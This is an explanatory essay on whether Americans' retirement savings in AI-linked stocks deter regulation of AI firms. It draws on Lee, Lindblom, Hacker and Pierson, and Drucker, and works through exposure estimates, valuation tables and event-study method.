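# Retirement savings in AI stocks as a political constraint on regulating AI

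## The argument and the pension system behind it

Most American workers who save for retirement through an employer now have an individual account whose value moves with financial markets. Much of that money is in company shares, and a handful of technology firms make up a large part of the US stock market. *AI-linked stocks* are listed shares whose price depends heavily on spending on artificial intelligence or revenue from it. The *exposure argument* is the claim that savers' dependence on the price of AI-linked stocks makes governments less willing to restrain AI firms and more willing to rescue them. Restraint covers safety rules, antitrust action and any enforced slowdown in AI development.

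The argument's premise is familiar from the financial press. Advisor Perspectives' *We're All AI Investors Now, and That's Risky* (2026) describes a country that became a nation of stock investors over 40 years and is now betting on AI, like it or not. The conclusion that these investments constrain AI regulation requires several further steps, some of which depend on how Americans save.

### How a worker comes to own AI shares

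For much of the twentieth century, the usual company pension in the United States was a defined-benefit plan, which promises retired workers a fixed income, typically calculated from salary and years of service. The employer invests money to fund the pensions and bears the loss first if the investments do badly (or the taxpayer does, where the employer is a government). From the 1980s onwards, private employers largely replaced these plans with defined-contribution plans, mainly the 401(k), in which the saver owns an account and bears its gains and losses. The change moved investment risk onto workers and made it easier for them to see, because a fall in share prices now reduces the balance on their own statements, where before it would have appeared as a shortfall in the company's fund.

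In principle, the owner of a 401(k) makes the choices. Dollars & Sense's *Retirement Savings in the Dark* contrasts this with a large pension fund, where an experienced professional oversees the investments. In practice, many workers never joined a plan, or joined but never picked an investment. The Pension Protection Act of 2006 encouraged employers to enrol workers automatically and let them opt out. Section 624(a) of the Act required regulations on how to invest the money of enrolled workers who had made no choice. In *Remarks by Commissioner Uyeda on the Diversification Deficit* (2025), Mark Uyeda of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, recounts that the Labor Department named target-date funds as one of the approved defaults in 2007.

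A target-date fund moves from stocks to bonds as a chosen retirement year nears. A worker aged 30 in 2026 might be placed in a 2060 fund that is mostly in stocks. Even if the worker does nothing for three decades, the fund will shift into bonds on its own schedule. Doing nothing is common. Hera Hyeonseo Lee (2026), in *Your 401(k) Is Propping Up the AI Bubble*, cites figures for plans run by Vanguard, a large fund company. By 2024, 61% of those plans enrolled workers automatically, and the plans that did so had a participation rate of 94%. About 84% of participants held target-date funds, and 71% of those holders had their whole account in a single one. The figures cover only Vanguard's clients and leave out everyone whose employer offers no plan.

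The last step is the index. Many target-date funds buy their shares through funds that copy a cap-weighted index, a list of stocks in which each company counts in proportion to its market value:

weight of a company = its market value ÷ the combined market value of all companies in the index

Suppose an index consists of three companies worth $600 billion, $300 billion and $100 billion. A $100 contribution to a fund that tracks it buys $60, $30 and $10 of their shares. If the largest company's share price doubles and the others don't change, its weight rises from 60% to 75% (1,200 ÷ 1,600). The fund doesn't need to trade, because its existing holding has grown by the same proportion, and $75 of the next $100 contribution goes into that company. This happens without the worker, the employer or the fund manager judging the company worth buying at the higher price.

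This is how a rise in AI share prices raises the AI share of ordinary retirement accounts. Lee estimates that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500, the main index of large US firms, make up roughly 40% of its weight, and concludes that about forty cents of every dollar going into a target-date fund that tracks the index is invested in them. That holds only for the part of a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Target-date funds also own bonds and usually foreign shares, so a fund with half its money in the S&P 500 would put about twenty cents of each dollar into the ten. Lee also selects these companies by size, and although Lee describes nearly all of them as AI-adjacent, they do not all depend on AI to the same degree.

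### Five links

Between the account statement and a vote in Congress the exposure argument makes five separate claims:

1. Savings depend on AI share prices, widely and heavily enough for a fall to hurt.
2. A rule that restrains AI firms would lower those prices.
3. Savers would notice the loss and blame the rule.
4. Politicians would expect this and hold back.
5. In a crash the same pressure would favour support for the firms, up to a bailout, meaning public money, guarantees or purchases that keep a firm or its investors from losses they would otherwise bear.

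Each step in the argument could be wrong even if the others are right, and the following sections examine them in turn. Even if savers own a lot of AI-linked stock, a licensing rule might not change its price, because investors expected the rule or because it burdens small rivals more than large firms. Prices could fall without savers noticing, or savers could notice and blame the companies. Legislators could expect savers to be angry and pass the rule anyway.

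The links in the argument do not all depend on one another, though. Legislators act on what they expect, so a mistaken belief that savers would punish them restrains them as much as a correct one. Evidence that voters ignore their portfolios therefore weakens the argument but does not refute it. The case for government support in a crash does not depend on regulation having caused the crash, since disappointing revenue could also make stocks fall and would leave savers just as much poorer. One can therefore reject the claim that retirement savings deter regulation and still accept the claim that they would prompt a rescue.

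### Lee's "structural constituency"

Lee is a doctoral researcher in sociology at Binghamton University who studies the financial structures behind AI infrastructure, according to ProMarket, the University of Chicago outlet that published the article on 5 May 2026. Lee asks whether a correction in AI shares, if warranted, is politically achievable, rather than joining the usual debate over whether the shares are a bubble. Lee doubts that it is, arguing that American retirement finance has created a "structural constituency" for AI capital, a mass of involuntary shareholders whose material interests lie with the continued growth of a few technology firms, whether or not those firms deliver what they promise. Unlike farmers or gun owners, who become a constituency by organising and making demands, these savers have no organisation and need none, because default settings brought them together,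 and many do not know that they belong.

Lee gives three examples of measures that this constituency would have reason to oppose: an antitrust case that breaks up Alphabet, a privacy law that restricts the data available for training language models, and labour protections that raise costs for firms replacing workers with AI. Each would "mechanically" reduce the retirement savings of the workers it was meant to protect. Lee writes that no senator wants to tell constituents their accounts fell 15% because of a measure the senator voted for. The loss is immediate and appears in dollars, while the benefits (less displacement, more privacy, weaker monopolies) are abstract and come later. Lee concludes that policy leans against intervention even without lobbying by AI firms.

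The asymmetry is limited because the costs are diffuse, as Lee says the benefits are. They are spread over tens of millions of accounts and are small in most of them. The costs differ in that they come early and savers can see them, so the argument depends heavily on whether savers check their accounts. The senator's 15% loss is also very large. With the ten largest companies at 40% of the S&P 500, an account held wholly in that index would lose 15% only if all ten fell by 37.5% and nothing else moved. For an account with half its money in the index, the ten would have to fall by 75%. Breaking up Alphabet could not cause a 15% loss in either account unless the rest of the market fell with it.

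Lee also argues that some workers' interests as savers are directly opposed to their interests as workers. By Lee's figures, workers received 54.4% of the income of US nonfarm businesses at the end of 2025, near the low point of a decades-long decline. When pay lags behind the cost of living, Lee reasons, workers cannot fund retirement by saving alone and come to rely on investment returns. AI valuations partly reflect an expectation that firms will spend less on labour, so clerical and administrative workers whose jobs AI threatens have a financial stake in their own displacement.

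Lee asserts, without figures, that the workers most at risk are also the ones who depend most on 401(k) returns. Showing that workers' interests as investors and as employees conflict also doesn't show which interest is larger. Imagine an office worker who earns $50,000 and has $40,000 saved, a fifth of it in AI-linked stocks. A 30% fall in those stocks costs $2,400, or about two and a half weeks' pay. Losing the job costs more than that within a month. The shares do provide crude insurance, because they would pay off if AI pushed wages down and profits up, but $8,000 in shares provides very little. A worker like this who weighed the two stakes dispassionately would back the labour protections. For Lee's argument to hold, the worker must feel the loss on the 401(k) statement more keenly than the risk to the job. That is possible, since the loss on the statement is certain and the loss of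 the job is not.

Lee also argues that the market cannot easily correct itself, because index funds own roughly a quarter of the S&P 500 and keep buying regardless of price. The exposure argument does not depend on mispricing, since even if every AI-linked stock were fairly priced, savers would lose money when a rule cut the firms' expected profits. Lee's case covers regulation but not bailouts, so the claim about support in a crash needs other evidence. Lee ends by proposing ways to restructure retirement finance, arguing that AI regulation will not become politically viable without them.

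### Lindblom and the automatic punishment of reform

The idea that markets discipline governments without anyone planning it is much older than AI. Its classic statement is *The Market as Prison* (1982), an essay by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, reprinted in Thomas Ferguson and Joel Rogers's *The Political Economy*. Lindblom asks how one would design a political system that resists change. A clever way would be to arrange institutions so that any attempt to alter them automatically triggers a punishment, before anyone has deliberated on whether the change is good. Lindblom finds no such mechanism around schools, churches, families or trade unions, but he does find one around business. When a government raises taxes on firms or makes them pay for pollution control, investment and employment fall.

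The explanation is that market societies leave enormous public tasks, such as organising the workforce and directing investment, to business people, who can't be commanded as government officials can and have to be induced. Anything business people dislike weakens the inducement. A manager who shelves a planned expansion on hearing of a coming regulation punishes the public without meaning to, just by running the firm prudently. Even discussion of a reform can be enough. Voters who suffer a slump remove the government and leave the executives in place, so the losses also reach the officials who decide on regulation. In Lindblom's home town, a chemical plant gave off fumes that irritated the eyes, and both town and state hesitated to act for fear that the plant would move away.

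According to the summary in Farrelly (2007), *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, Lindblom concludes that every democracy has arisen alongside a market system, yet no market society can become fully democratic, because the market imprisons policy. But Lindblom's essay also says that the market represses change without wholly stopping it, that firms often predict disaster from reforms they know they can live with, and that governments sometimes escape the market's punishment by attaching new benefits for business to a reform. One example is the loan guarantees for the carmaker Chrysler, which also blamed its troubles on environmental rules (almost certainly wrongly, in Lindblom's view). Chrysler thus used the cost of regulation as a reason for public support, which joins the two halves of the exposure argument.

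Lee keeps the structure of Lindblom's argument but changes the punishment. In Lindblom's version, firms invest less and people lose their jobs. He mentions stockholders only in a list of those harmed, which also includes farmers and young people looking for a first job. In Lee's version, much of the electorate owns stock, and the punishment is a lower share price. This punishment is faster because prices can fall within minutes of an announcement, without any manager having to cancel an investment.

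A fall in share prices is also a less reliable guide to harm than unemployment, which is a real loss to the economy. A share price can fall because a rule has moved money from shareholders to customers, as a successful antitrust case is supposed to do, and output may even rise. If Lee is right, savers' exposure can block reforms that would leave the country as a whole better off, including some that Lindblom's mechanism would not block. But a legislator who could show that a rule lowers share prices without eliminating jobs would have an answer to Lee's senator that the officials in Lindblom's town did not have.

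### Structural power and lobbying

Political scientists call what Lindblom described *structural power*, the influence a business has because governments fear the economic results of hurting it, even if it never lobbies. Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, contrast it with instrumental power, which firms exercise through campaign contributions, lobbying and getting their supporters into government posts. Lobbying leaves traces such as meetings, payments and draft amendments, but the only result of structural power may be that nobody introduces a bill. In practice the two often mix. Good Authority, a political science site, cites the Swedish industrialist Jacob Wallenberg, who told the *Financial Times* before an election that entrepreneurs might leave the country. Entrepreneurs have structural power because they can leave, and telling a newspaper that they might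 is a way of using it.

Critics of Lindblom pointed out that market economies differ widely in how they treat business and that governments regularly pass laws over its objections. Hacker and Pierson answer that structural power varies, and each of the conditions they set out bears on AI. Structural power depends on how far policy makers believe the threat, which in Lindblom's version is to withhold or move investment. Lee's version does not require a mobile firm, since shares in a company that cannot relocate fall too. Structural power comes into play only when a policy threatens profits. And since rules hurt some businesses and help others, the signal is often mixed. This is especially true for an index fund, which holds the AI firms along with their customers and competitors, so a saver who loses on one company when a rule passes may gain on another in the same fund.

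Hacker and Pierson add that structural power is only a signal. It can push an option off the agenda, but it does not determine which rule a government writes, and lobbying matters more at that stage. A study of AI policy that looked only at lobbying records would therefore miss the options that structural power had kept off the agenda, while one that attributed every clause favourable to AI firms to savers' influence would overlook the role of lobbying.

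Their main case concerns pensions. Before the 1930s, American states held back from social insurance because they feared that firms would move to a neighbouring state. This constraint had looked permanent, but it loosened within a few years when the Great Depression shifted the decision to the federal government, which firms could not escape so easily. Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935, although many employers resisted.

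Scholars still disagree about how automatic the mechanism is. Culpepper (2015), in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, notes that older work struggled to explain why business loses so often, and prefers to treat structural power as mutual dependence between states and firms. Kalaitzake (2022), in *Structural Power without the Structure*, defends the older view on the grounds that theories like Lindblom's explain why some policies are never considered, while bargaining theories explain which policy a government selects. Lee is closer to the older view, since the savers in the article do not bargain and the firms do not need to. This makes the claim hard to test, because the best evidence for it would be rules that nobody proposed.

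*Institutional Sources of Business Power* (2020) adds another form of business influence, which arises when the state delegates public functions to private business and then finds the arrangement hard to undo. The retirement system fits this description well. Congress left a large part of retirement income to employers and fund companies, and the default rules of 2006 and 2007 deepened that reliance. On this reading, part of the constraint comes from the delegation, so it would outlast the AI boom and benefit whichever companies then led the index.

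### Drucker and the workers who own industry

The other precursor of Lee's argument is *The Unseen Revolution* (Drucker, 1976), in which the management writer Peter Drucker declared that the United States had become the first truly socialist country. He reasoned that if socialism means that workers own the means of production, American workers had achieved it through their pension funds. The funds of business employees owned at least 25% of the equity capital of American business, and those of public employees, teachers and the self-employed owned at least another 10%. Drucker expected the total to reach 50% or more by 1985 and about two-thirds before the end of the century, but it grew more slowly. Fifteen years later, in *The Governance of Corporations*, he estimated that all institutional investors, mainly pension funds, held close to 40% of the common stock of large companies.

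Drucker traced the change to the pension fund that General Motors set up in 1950 under its chief executive, Charles Wilson. In Troy Media's (2016) account, Wilson rejected a fund of government bonds as too expensive for the pension it would yield. He also rejected a fund of General Motors shares as too risky, because workers would depend on one firm for both wages and pension. He pointed to anthracite coal, which was the most profitable American industry in 1925 and was gone fifteen years later. The General Motors fund therefore bought shares across the whole economy, and some 8,000 new plans copied it within a year. A cap-weighted index follows the same principle, but it gives less of the protection Wilson wanted when ten companies make up 40% of the index.

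Drucker saw that ownership of this kind might restrict policy. In a passage reprinted in *The Daily Drucker*, he called penalties on capital formation "a luxury that a society under pension-fund socialism" can ill afford. He was concerned with investment and the cost of supporting a growing number of retired people, so his argument is closer to Lindblom's than to Lee's. An early reviewer, Bruce-Briggs, came closer to the exposure argument in *The New Investors*, which suggested that organised labour might have to rethink its support for taxes on corporate profits once its own money was at stake.

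Yet the same review gives a reason why this might not happen. Pension funds owed their members a fixed sum, like an annuity, and a pensioner was likely to be "only dimly aware" of where the cheque came from. Members did not control the funds either, and the writer Richard Minns was still complaining about this in 1996, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Pension Fund Socialism*. Drucker conceded in his book's chapter on political lessons that pension-fund ownership had so far had very little impact on American politics, or even on its rhetoric.

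Lee's version starts from the 401(k), whereas the workers in Drucker's account owned industry through defined-benefit plans. Under those plans, a fall in the market hit the employer first and might never affect the workers. The holder of a 401(k) takes the loss directly and can watch it happen on a phone. (Lee's example of a municipal employee in Texas is awkward, because many American public employees still have defined-benefit pensions.) Lee's savers also have heavy holdings in a few companies in one industry, rather than broad ownership of American business, which gives them a stake in particular regulatory decisions as well as in the general health of the economy. As in Drucker's 1976 account, the owners lack control, because savers in a default fund do not pick the companies and the fund manager normally casts the shareholder votes. Any influence their ownership has on AI policy therefore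 has to come through elections and through what politicians believe about savers.

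## How much of whose savings is at stake

Politicians have little reason to fear savers' losses unless those losses are big enough for savers to mind. Anyone with an account statement can estimate their size:

AI exposure = account balance × share of the balance in stocks × share of those stocks that is AI-linked

If a saver has $100,000, with 70% in stocks and 30% of those stocks AI-linked, then $21,000 is in AI-linked stocks. If their price fell 20%, the saver would lose $4,200, though whether a rule would cause a fall of that size is a separate question. The saver's account statement shows the balance, and the fund's factsheet shows the share in stocks. Most of the disagreement is about the AI-linked share, because it depends on which companies count.

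### Which companies count

Published figures for how much of the S&P 500's value is in AI-related or very large companies range from a third to nearly a half, depending on which companies are counted. *Your retirement account is probably invested in AI* (2026), a segment from the American public-radio business programme Marketplace, gives a third for the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla). *In the Shadows of Giants*, from S&P Dow Jones Indices, the company that runs the index, gives almost 40% for the ten largest companies in mid-2025. *Do You Know How Much of Your 401(k) Is Riding* (FitzGerald, 2026) uses an estimate of 48% for all AI-related stocks from The Kobeissi Letter, a market newsletter.

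These figures can all be right, because they count different groups of companies and come from dates more than a year apart. The Magnificent Seven are technology companies that led the market. They include Apple, which mainly sells phones, but not Broadcom, which designs AI chips. The ten largest companies are chosen by size alone, and in mid-2025 they included Berkshire Hathaway, a conglomerate built around insurance. If the ten are still near 40%, a count of 48% must also include many smaller companies, most likely other chipmakers and firms that supply data centres with power and cooling equipment.

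A fourth figure is close to the 40% but does not confirm it, because it measures holdings by sector. *AI's entry-level hiring nightmare is another gift to boomers' retirement plans* (Gioino, 2026) cites data from the research firm Morningstar showing that the ten largest mutual funds in 401(k) plans hold an average of 38% in technology and communication services. These sectors include telephone and film companies but exclude Amazon and Tesla, which the usual classifications put under consumer goods and services.

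All these counts treat a company as either wholly AI-linked or not at all. Amazon is counted because, by FitzGerald's figures, it plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, but it would still have a shopping business if demand for AI collapsed. The exposure is therefore the amount of savings that a fall in these companies' share prices would affect, and only part of it depends on AI. Nvidia comes closest to being wholly AI-linked because it earns most of its revenue from AI chips. FitzGerald gives its weight as 7.5%.

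Someone judging a particular rule can avoid much of this problem by counting only the companies the rule would affect. Those would be Alphabet for a case to break it up, and Nvidia and the other chipmakers for a limit on chip exports. An account of $100,000 held entirely in the index has only $7,500 in Nvidia. The broad 48% suits a measure that would hit the whole industry, such as an enforced slowdown in AI development, but it exaggerates what savers have at stake in a narrower one.

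The weights should come from the index provider or the fund's own list of holdings, on a date close to the decision, because they change with share prices and with the index's membership, including when newly listed AI companies join. The S&P 500 includes only US companies (S&P Dow Jones Indices, 2025), so it excludes the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which a fund of foreign shares may well hold. It also has no overlap with the provider's indices of mid-sized and small companies, so a fund that buys the whole US market has a somewhat smaller share of its money in the largest companies than an S&P 500 fund does.

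*In the Shadows of Giants*, the index provider's paper, describes the 2025 level of concentration as the highest since the mid-1960s, so ten companies have dominated the market before. But in the 1960s, workers with a company pension mostly had defined-benefit plans, so the combination of a concentrated index and individual accounts is new.

### Three households

FitzGerald's example is a married couple close to retirement with $720,000 of their 401(k) in an S&P 500 fund. If AI-related stocks are 48% of the fund, the couple has $345,600 in them, including $54,000 in Nvidia. Counting only the Magnificent Seven, which make up one third of the fund, lowers the total by more than $100,000, to $240,000.

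The example also assumes that all $720,000 is in American stocks. A target-date fund for someone about to retire might hold 60% of its money in stocks, with 60% of those stocks in US companies. Counting 48% of the US stocks as AI-related, the same couple would have about $124,000 in AI-related stocks, little more than a third of FitzGerald's figure.

The calculations for the three households below use that split between US and foreign stocks. They treat the US stocks as an S&P 500 fund and count no foreign company as AI-linked, so they slightly understate the exposure of anyone whose fund holds TSMC.

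| | Worker aged 30 | Near-retiree aged 60 | Household with no stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement balance | $20,000 | $670,000 | $0 |
| Share in stocks | 90% | 60% | none |
| Amount in S&P 500 companies | $10,800 | $241,200 | $0 |
| Exposure, seven technology companies (one third) | $3,600 | $80,400 | $0 |
| Exposure, ten largest companies (40%) | $4,300 | $96,500 | $0 |
| Exposure, broad newsletter count (48%) | $5,200 | $115,800 | $0 |
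| Net worth | $33,000 | $1,000,000 | $60,000 |
| Exposure as a share of net worth | 11–16% | 8–12% | 0% |

The young worker's net worth is the median for families headed by someone under 35 (Beren 2026, *Median Net Worth by Age, According to the Fed*). The $20,000 balance is deliberately small compared with that age group's mean of $48,400 (FitzGerald 2026, *Average Retirement Savings by Age, According to the Fed*). The near-retiree's balance is close to the mean of $670,200 for ages 55 to 64, and the million-dollar net worth puts the household in roughly the top third of its age group. The household with no stocks is invented, and most of its $60,000 is home equity.

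As a share of net worth, the worker is at least as exposed as the near-retiree, with under a twentieth of the money at stake. But the same percentage loss affects them very differently. Suppose the ten largest companies fall by 30% and nothing else moves. The worker loses about $1,300, has more than three decades to recover, and buys shares at the lower price with every new contribution. A young saver can even come out ahead from a fall that later reverses. The near-retiree loses about $29,000. At a withdrawal rate of 4% a year, that means about $1,160 less to live on each year, and there is little time to make it up. Gioino draws the same contrast between a 32-year-old and a 67-year-old. For the exposure argument, then, dollars and age matter more than the share of net worth. (That share can also mislead for young people with student loans, whose net worth may be close to zero or negative.)

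The near-retiree is wealthier than a typical person of 60. A few very large accounts pull up the mean retirement balance at ages 55 to 64, which is well above the median net worth of families in that age group. Beren gives that median as $411,900, including the house. A family of that age with median net worth and a retirement account of $106,000, the median for account holders of all ages, would have about $15,300 in the ten largest companies through the same target-date fund, or under 4% of its net worth. A 30% fall in those companies' shares would cost it about $4,600.

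### Who owns the stocks

The best source on American families' holdings is the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances, which is run every three years. The 2025 results appear in *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (Federal Reserve, 2026). *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (Beren, 2026) reports that 56% of families own some stock, counting funds and retirement accounts, down from 58% in 2022. More than two-fifths of families therefore own no stock, in AI companies or any others. Only 19% own shares in individual companies directly. Gallup's April 2026 poll, cited by The Motley Fool, found that 58% of adults own stock, the first meaningful decline since 2016.

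In 2025, 54.9% of families had a retirement account, and the median account held $106,000, up 11% since 2022 (Revell 2026, *Americans' retirement savings grow as more families participate in plans*). Participation is higher among people of working age, at about 70% for those aged 45 to 64 on a broad definition of a plan (Beren 2026, *65.1% of Working-Age Families Have a Retirement Plan, Up From 64.4%*). In the 2022 survey, the mean balance was $333,940, nearly four times the median of $87,000 (Williams 2026, *The Average American Has $333,940 Saved for Retirement*).

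Even the median balance overstates what the typical family holds, because it excludes families without an account. If 45.1% of families have no account, the median family overall is in the bottom tenth of account holders by balance. Its retirement exposure to AI-linked stocks is likely to be very small.

At the other end, ownership is extremely concentrated. Liverance (2026), in *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5*, uses the Fed's Distributional Financial Accounts, which estimate each quarter how much different groups own. In the second quarter of 2026, the wealthiest tenth of households held 88% of the stocks and mutual funds that households own outside pensions and retirement accounts. The next four-tenths held 11% and the bottom half 0.6%. (The notes to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*, one of the series in these accounts, explain that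 they combine quarterly national totals with the three-yearly survey, so between surveys the split between groups is partly an estimate.)

The 88% that sceptics often quote as the top tenth's share excludes retirement accounts, the accounts the exposure argument is about. Liverance also gives a figure that includes them, about 82%, calculated from the 2025 survey. Retirement accounts do spread ownership, but much less than the number of people holding them suggests.

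Stock ownership also varies by age. By Gioino's figures, baby boomers are about 20% of the US population and hold 54% of US stocks. *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that in the 2025 survey, families headed by someone aged 75 or over are now the wealthiest age group, while the youngest families lost wealth. But the boomers' 54% and the top tenth's 82% largely overlap, because wealthy households tend to be older, and an ordinary retired couple may own few shares or none.

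Households as a whole have more at stake than in earlier booms. Stocks made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026), compared with about 27% in early 2000, as the internet boom peaked. This is a reason to expect a crash to do more economic damage than the one in 2000, since wealthy households might cut their spending sharply. But the overall share is little help in estimating how many voters would suffer a serious loss in their own accounts.

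### Wide but shallow

These numbers support the objection that, although many people own AI-linked stocks, most own too little for it to affect their vote. The clearest evidence comes from the 2022 survey figures in *58% of Americans Own Stocks* (Beren, 2026). The median holding was $12,600 among stock owners in the bottom half of the income distribution and $608,000 among those in the top tenth. Even if the whole $12,600 tracked the S&P 500, about $5,000 would be in the ten largest companies, and a 30% fall in their share prices would cost the owner about $1,500. On the same assumptions, the median owner in the top tenth would lose about $73,000.

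Defenders of the exposure argument can reply that the people with the most to lose from a fall in AI shares, who tend to be older and richer, are also the most likely to vote. According to the Census Bureau, 76% of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted in the 2020 presidential election, compared with 51% of those aged 18 to 24. Turnout also rises with income, and richer people can more easily give money to campaigns.

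Wealthy households' higher turnout increases their share of the vote, but it can't offset ownership this concentrated. Suppose that the wealthiest tenth of households contain a tenth of adults, that 85% of them vote, and that overall turnout is 65%. They would own about 82% of the stock but cast only about 13% of the votes. A politician afraid of losing their support would be worried about a fairly small group, many of whom have settled party loyalties and other reasons to dislike regulation.

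A group's share of the total is also the wrong measure of how much its members would mind a loss. A couple with $400,000 in a 401(k) and a paid-off house owns a negligible fraction of the stock market, yet a fall in AI shares could delay their retirement. The constituency is strongest among people like them, in their fifties and sixties, who have saved enough to notice a loss but too little to absorb it easily. Liverance calculates that 32.3% of families aged 55 to 64 have a net worth of at least $1 million, so the group is a large share of that age group. It is still a minority of the electorate, and much smaller than the mass of involuntary shareholders that Lee describes.

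So the first link holds for some voters but not for most. That minority could still decide a close election, and politicians may overestimate its size. But the argument should start from the number of likely voters who would lose more than some painful amount, say $10,000, if shares in the companies a rule affects fell by a given percentage, rather than from the number of Americans with a 401(k). If shares in the ten largest companies fell 30%, a saver in a target-date fund with 60% in stocks would need a balance of about $230,000 to lose that much, which is more than twice the median balance.

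### When the pension is a promise

Account balances also miss the many teachers, police officers and other public employees with defined-benefit plans. A worker in one of these plans can have no stocks by the survey's count and still depend on a fund that owns Nvidia. If AI shares fall, the employer normally has to fill the gap between the fund's assets and the pensions it owes:

required yearly contribution = cost of the pension rights earned that year + yearly payment towards the gap

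A city pension fund with $1 billion, half of it in stocks and split between US and foreign companies as in the examples above, would have about $120 million in the ten largest companies. A 30% fall in their shares would cost the fund $36 million. If the city made up the loss over 20 years and the fund assumed a 7% return, the city would pay about $3.4 million more a year, or 1.7% of a $200 million payroll. The money would have to come from higher taxes or cuts elsewhere in the budget, although some public plans pass part of the cost to employees through higher contributions or smaller inflation increases in their pensions.

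Split among the city's 100,000 households, the cost is about $34 a year each. The household with no stocks pays its share too, so it has a small exposure. But it is unlikely to connect a slightly higher tax bill, or a library that closes earlier, with a vote in Congress on AI.

The cost also arrives slowly, because many public funds phase investment gains and losses into their accounts over several years so that one bad year doesn't upset the budget. If the city's fund uses five years, it recognises only $7.2 million of the loss in the first year, and the contribution rises by about $0.7 million. The city council, which had no part in the decision, has to cover the full increase years later, when some of the legislators who voted for the rule may have left office.

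Public pension losses therefore reach politics mainly through public-sector unions and officials such as mayors, state treasurers and pension trustees. They are few compared with 401(k) holders, but they have actuaries to calculate the losses and regular contact with legislators. Their influence is also easier to trace than savers' influence, because they leave letters, testimony and budget documents. If a private employer fails and leaves its pension plan short of money, a federal insurer, the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, covers benefits up to a limit.

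Anyone assessing the exposure argument for a state or country should therefore find out how its people save before adding up their AI-linked stock, because two places with identical holdings could face different pressures.

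## What a rule would do to share prices

The near-retiree with $96,500 in the ten largest companies loses money from an AI rule only if the rule lowers those companies' share prices. The size of the drop depends mainly on whether the rule adds a cost for the companies or slows their growth.

### Costs, delays and caps

A share entitles its owner to part of a company's future profits. Investors value a profit less the longer they have to wait for it, so they discount it by the return they require on an investment of similar risk:

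value of a company = profit in year 1 ÷ (1 + r) + profit in year 2 ÷ (1 + r)² + profit in year 3 ÷ (1 + r)³ + …

The profits are the ones investors expect, and r is the yearly return they require. (Strictly, it is the cash a company can pay out that counts, which is lower than profit while the company is investing heavily.)

Suppose investors expect an AI company to earn $100 billion next year, and its profit to grow by 15% a year up to the tenth year and by 4% a year after that. They require a return of 10%, which is plausible for late 2026. Ten-year US government bonds yielded 5.28% in early October, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026), and the rest of the 10% is compensation for risk. The formula gives a value of $3.47 trillion, about 35 times next year's profit. If investors expected profit to stay at $100 billion forever, the company would be worth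 $1 trillion, so about 70% of its value comes from expected growth.

The last column of the table assumes that the ten largest companies all resemble this one, that the rule affects them equally and that nothing else changes.

| Effect of the rule | Company's value | Change | Near-retiree's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $3,470 billion | none | none |
| Cost of $1 billion, once | $3,469 billion | −0.03% | $28 |
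| Cost of $1 billion a year, rising 4% a year | $3,454 billion | −0.5% | $460 |
| New models a year late, company then catches up | $3,458 billion | −0.4% | $340 |
| New models a year late, company never catches up | $3,246 billion | −6.5% | $6,200 |
| Growth of 10% instead of 15% until year ten | $2,485 billion | −28% | $27,400 |
| Growth of 5% instead of 15% until year ten | $1,781 billion | −49% | $47,000 |

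A one-year delay costs a company little if it catches up, because it loses only one year's extra profit. If it never catches up, every later profit arrives a year late and the loss is about eighteen times as large. A cap on growth does the most damage because its effect compounds. If profit grows at 10% a year instead of 15%, it is a third lower in the tenth year and in every year after that.

Comparing these losses with the market's movement in an ordinary month shows whether a saver could notice them. The S&P 500's monthly return has a long-run standard deviation of roughly 4%, so it falls within 4 percentage points of its average in about two months out of three. The near-retiree has $241,200 in the index, so 4% is about $9,600. Only the two caps on growth cost more than that. But ordinary movements go up as well as down, and a loss from a rule does not reverse just because it is small.

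A rule, or just the prospect of one, can also change r. Shen (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty* that firms developing AI face more regulatory uncertainty and that investors want a higher return for bearing it. In the example, raising r from 10% to 10.5% cuts the company's value by 9%, more than the permanent one-year delay does. Uncertainty can cause such a rise without any rule passing, so a clear, moderate rule could raise share prices if it ended a long argument about what the rules would be.

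### How an event study works

Economists measure the effect of a real announcement on a share price with an event study, which compares the price move with the move expected from the wider market's performance. For example, on the evening of Tuesday 15 April 2025, Nvidia announced a $5.5 billion charge because the US government had restricted exports of its H20 AI chip to China (Nellis and Freifeld, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*). Its shares closed 6.9% lower on Wednesday, while the S&P 500 fell 2.2% (Associated Press, *U.S. stocks drop as Nvidia slides*, 2025).

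The calculation starts with the return one would have expected without the news:

expected return = α + β × market return

Here β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its average return when the market is flat. Researchers estimate both from an earlier period, so that the news cannot affect them. If Nvidia's β was 2, which is plausible for a chipmaker, and α was negligible over one day, the expected return was −4.4%. The abnormal return is the part that the market does not explain:

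abnormal return = actual return − expected return = −6.9% − (−4.4%) = −2.5%

With a β of 1, the abnormal return would have been −4.7%, so the choice of β matters a good deal. Researchers then add up the abnormal returns over an event window, the days on which they think the news could have affected the price. A short window misses leaks and slow reactions, but a long one takes in unrelated news.

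The last step is to compare the result with the share's usual daily variation. If a company's daily abnormal return typically varies by 1.5 percentage points, a one-day move has to reach about 3% before it is unlikely to be chance. For a company worth $2.6 trillion, 3% is $78 billion. An event study of one such company could not detect a compliance cost of $1 billion, or even $10 billion, so finding no measurable reaction does not rule out a cost that is large in dollars but small relative to the company's value.

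Choosing the wrong date can ruin the estimate. The government told Nvidia about the licence requirement on 9 April, according to the company's results for the quarter (NVIDIA, 2025), but investors didn't learn of it until 15 April. The S&P 500 rose 9.5% on 9 April because President Trump had paused most of his new tariffs, as ABC News reported in *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday, 4/9/2025* (2025). An event study using that date would measure the effect of the chip restriction during one of the largest rallies since the Second World War. A one-day window starting on 16 April would miss part of the fall if people who knew about the restriction had sold shares between the two earlier dates.

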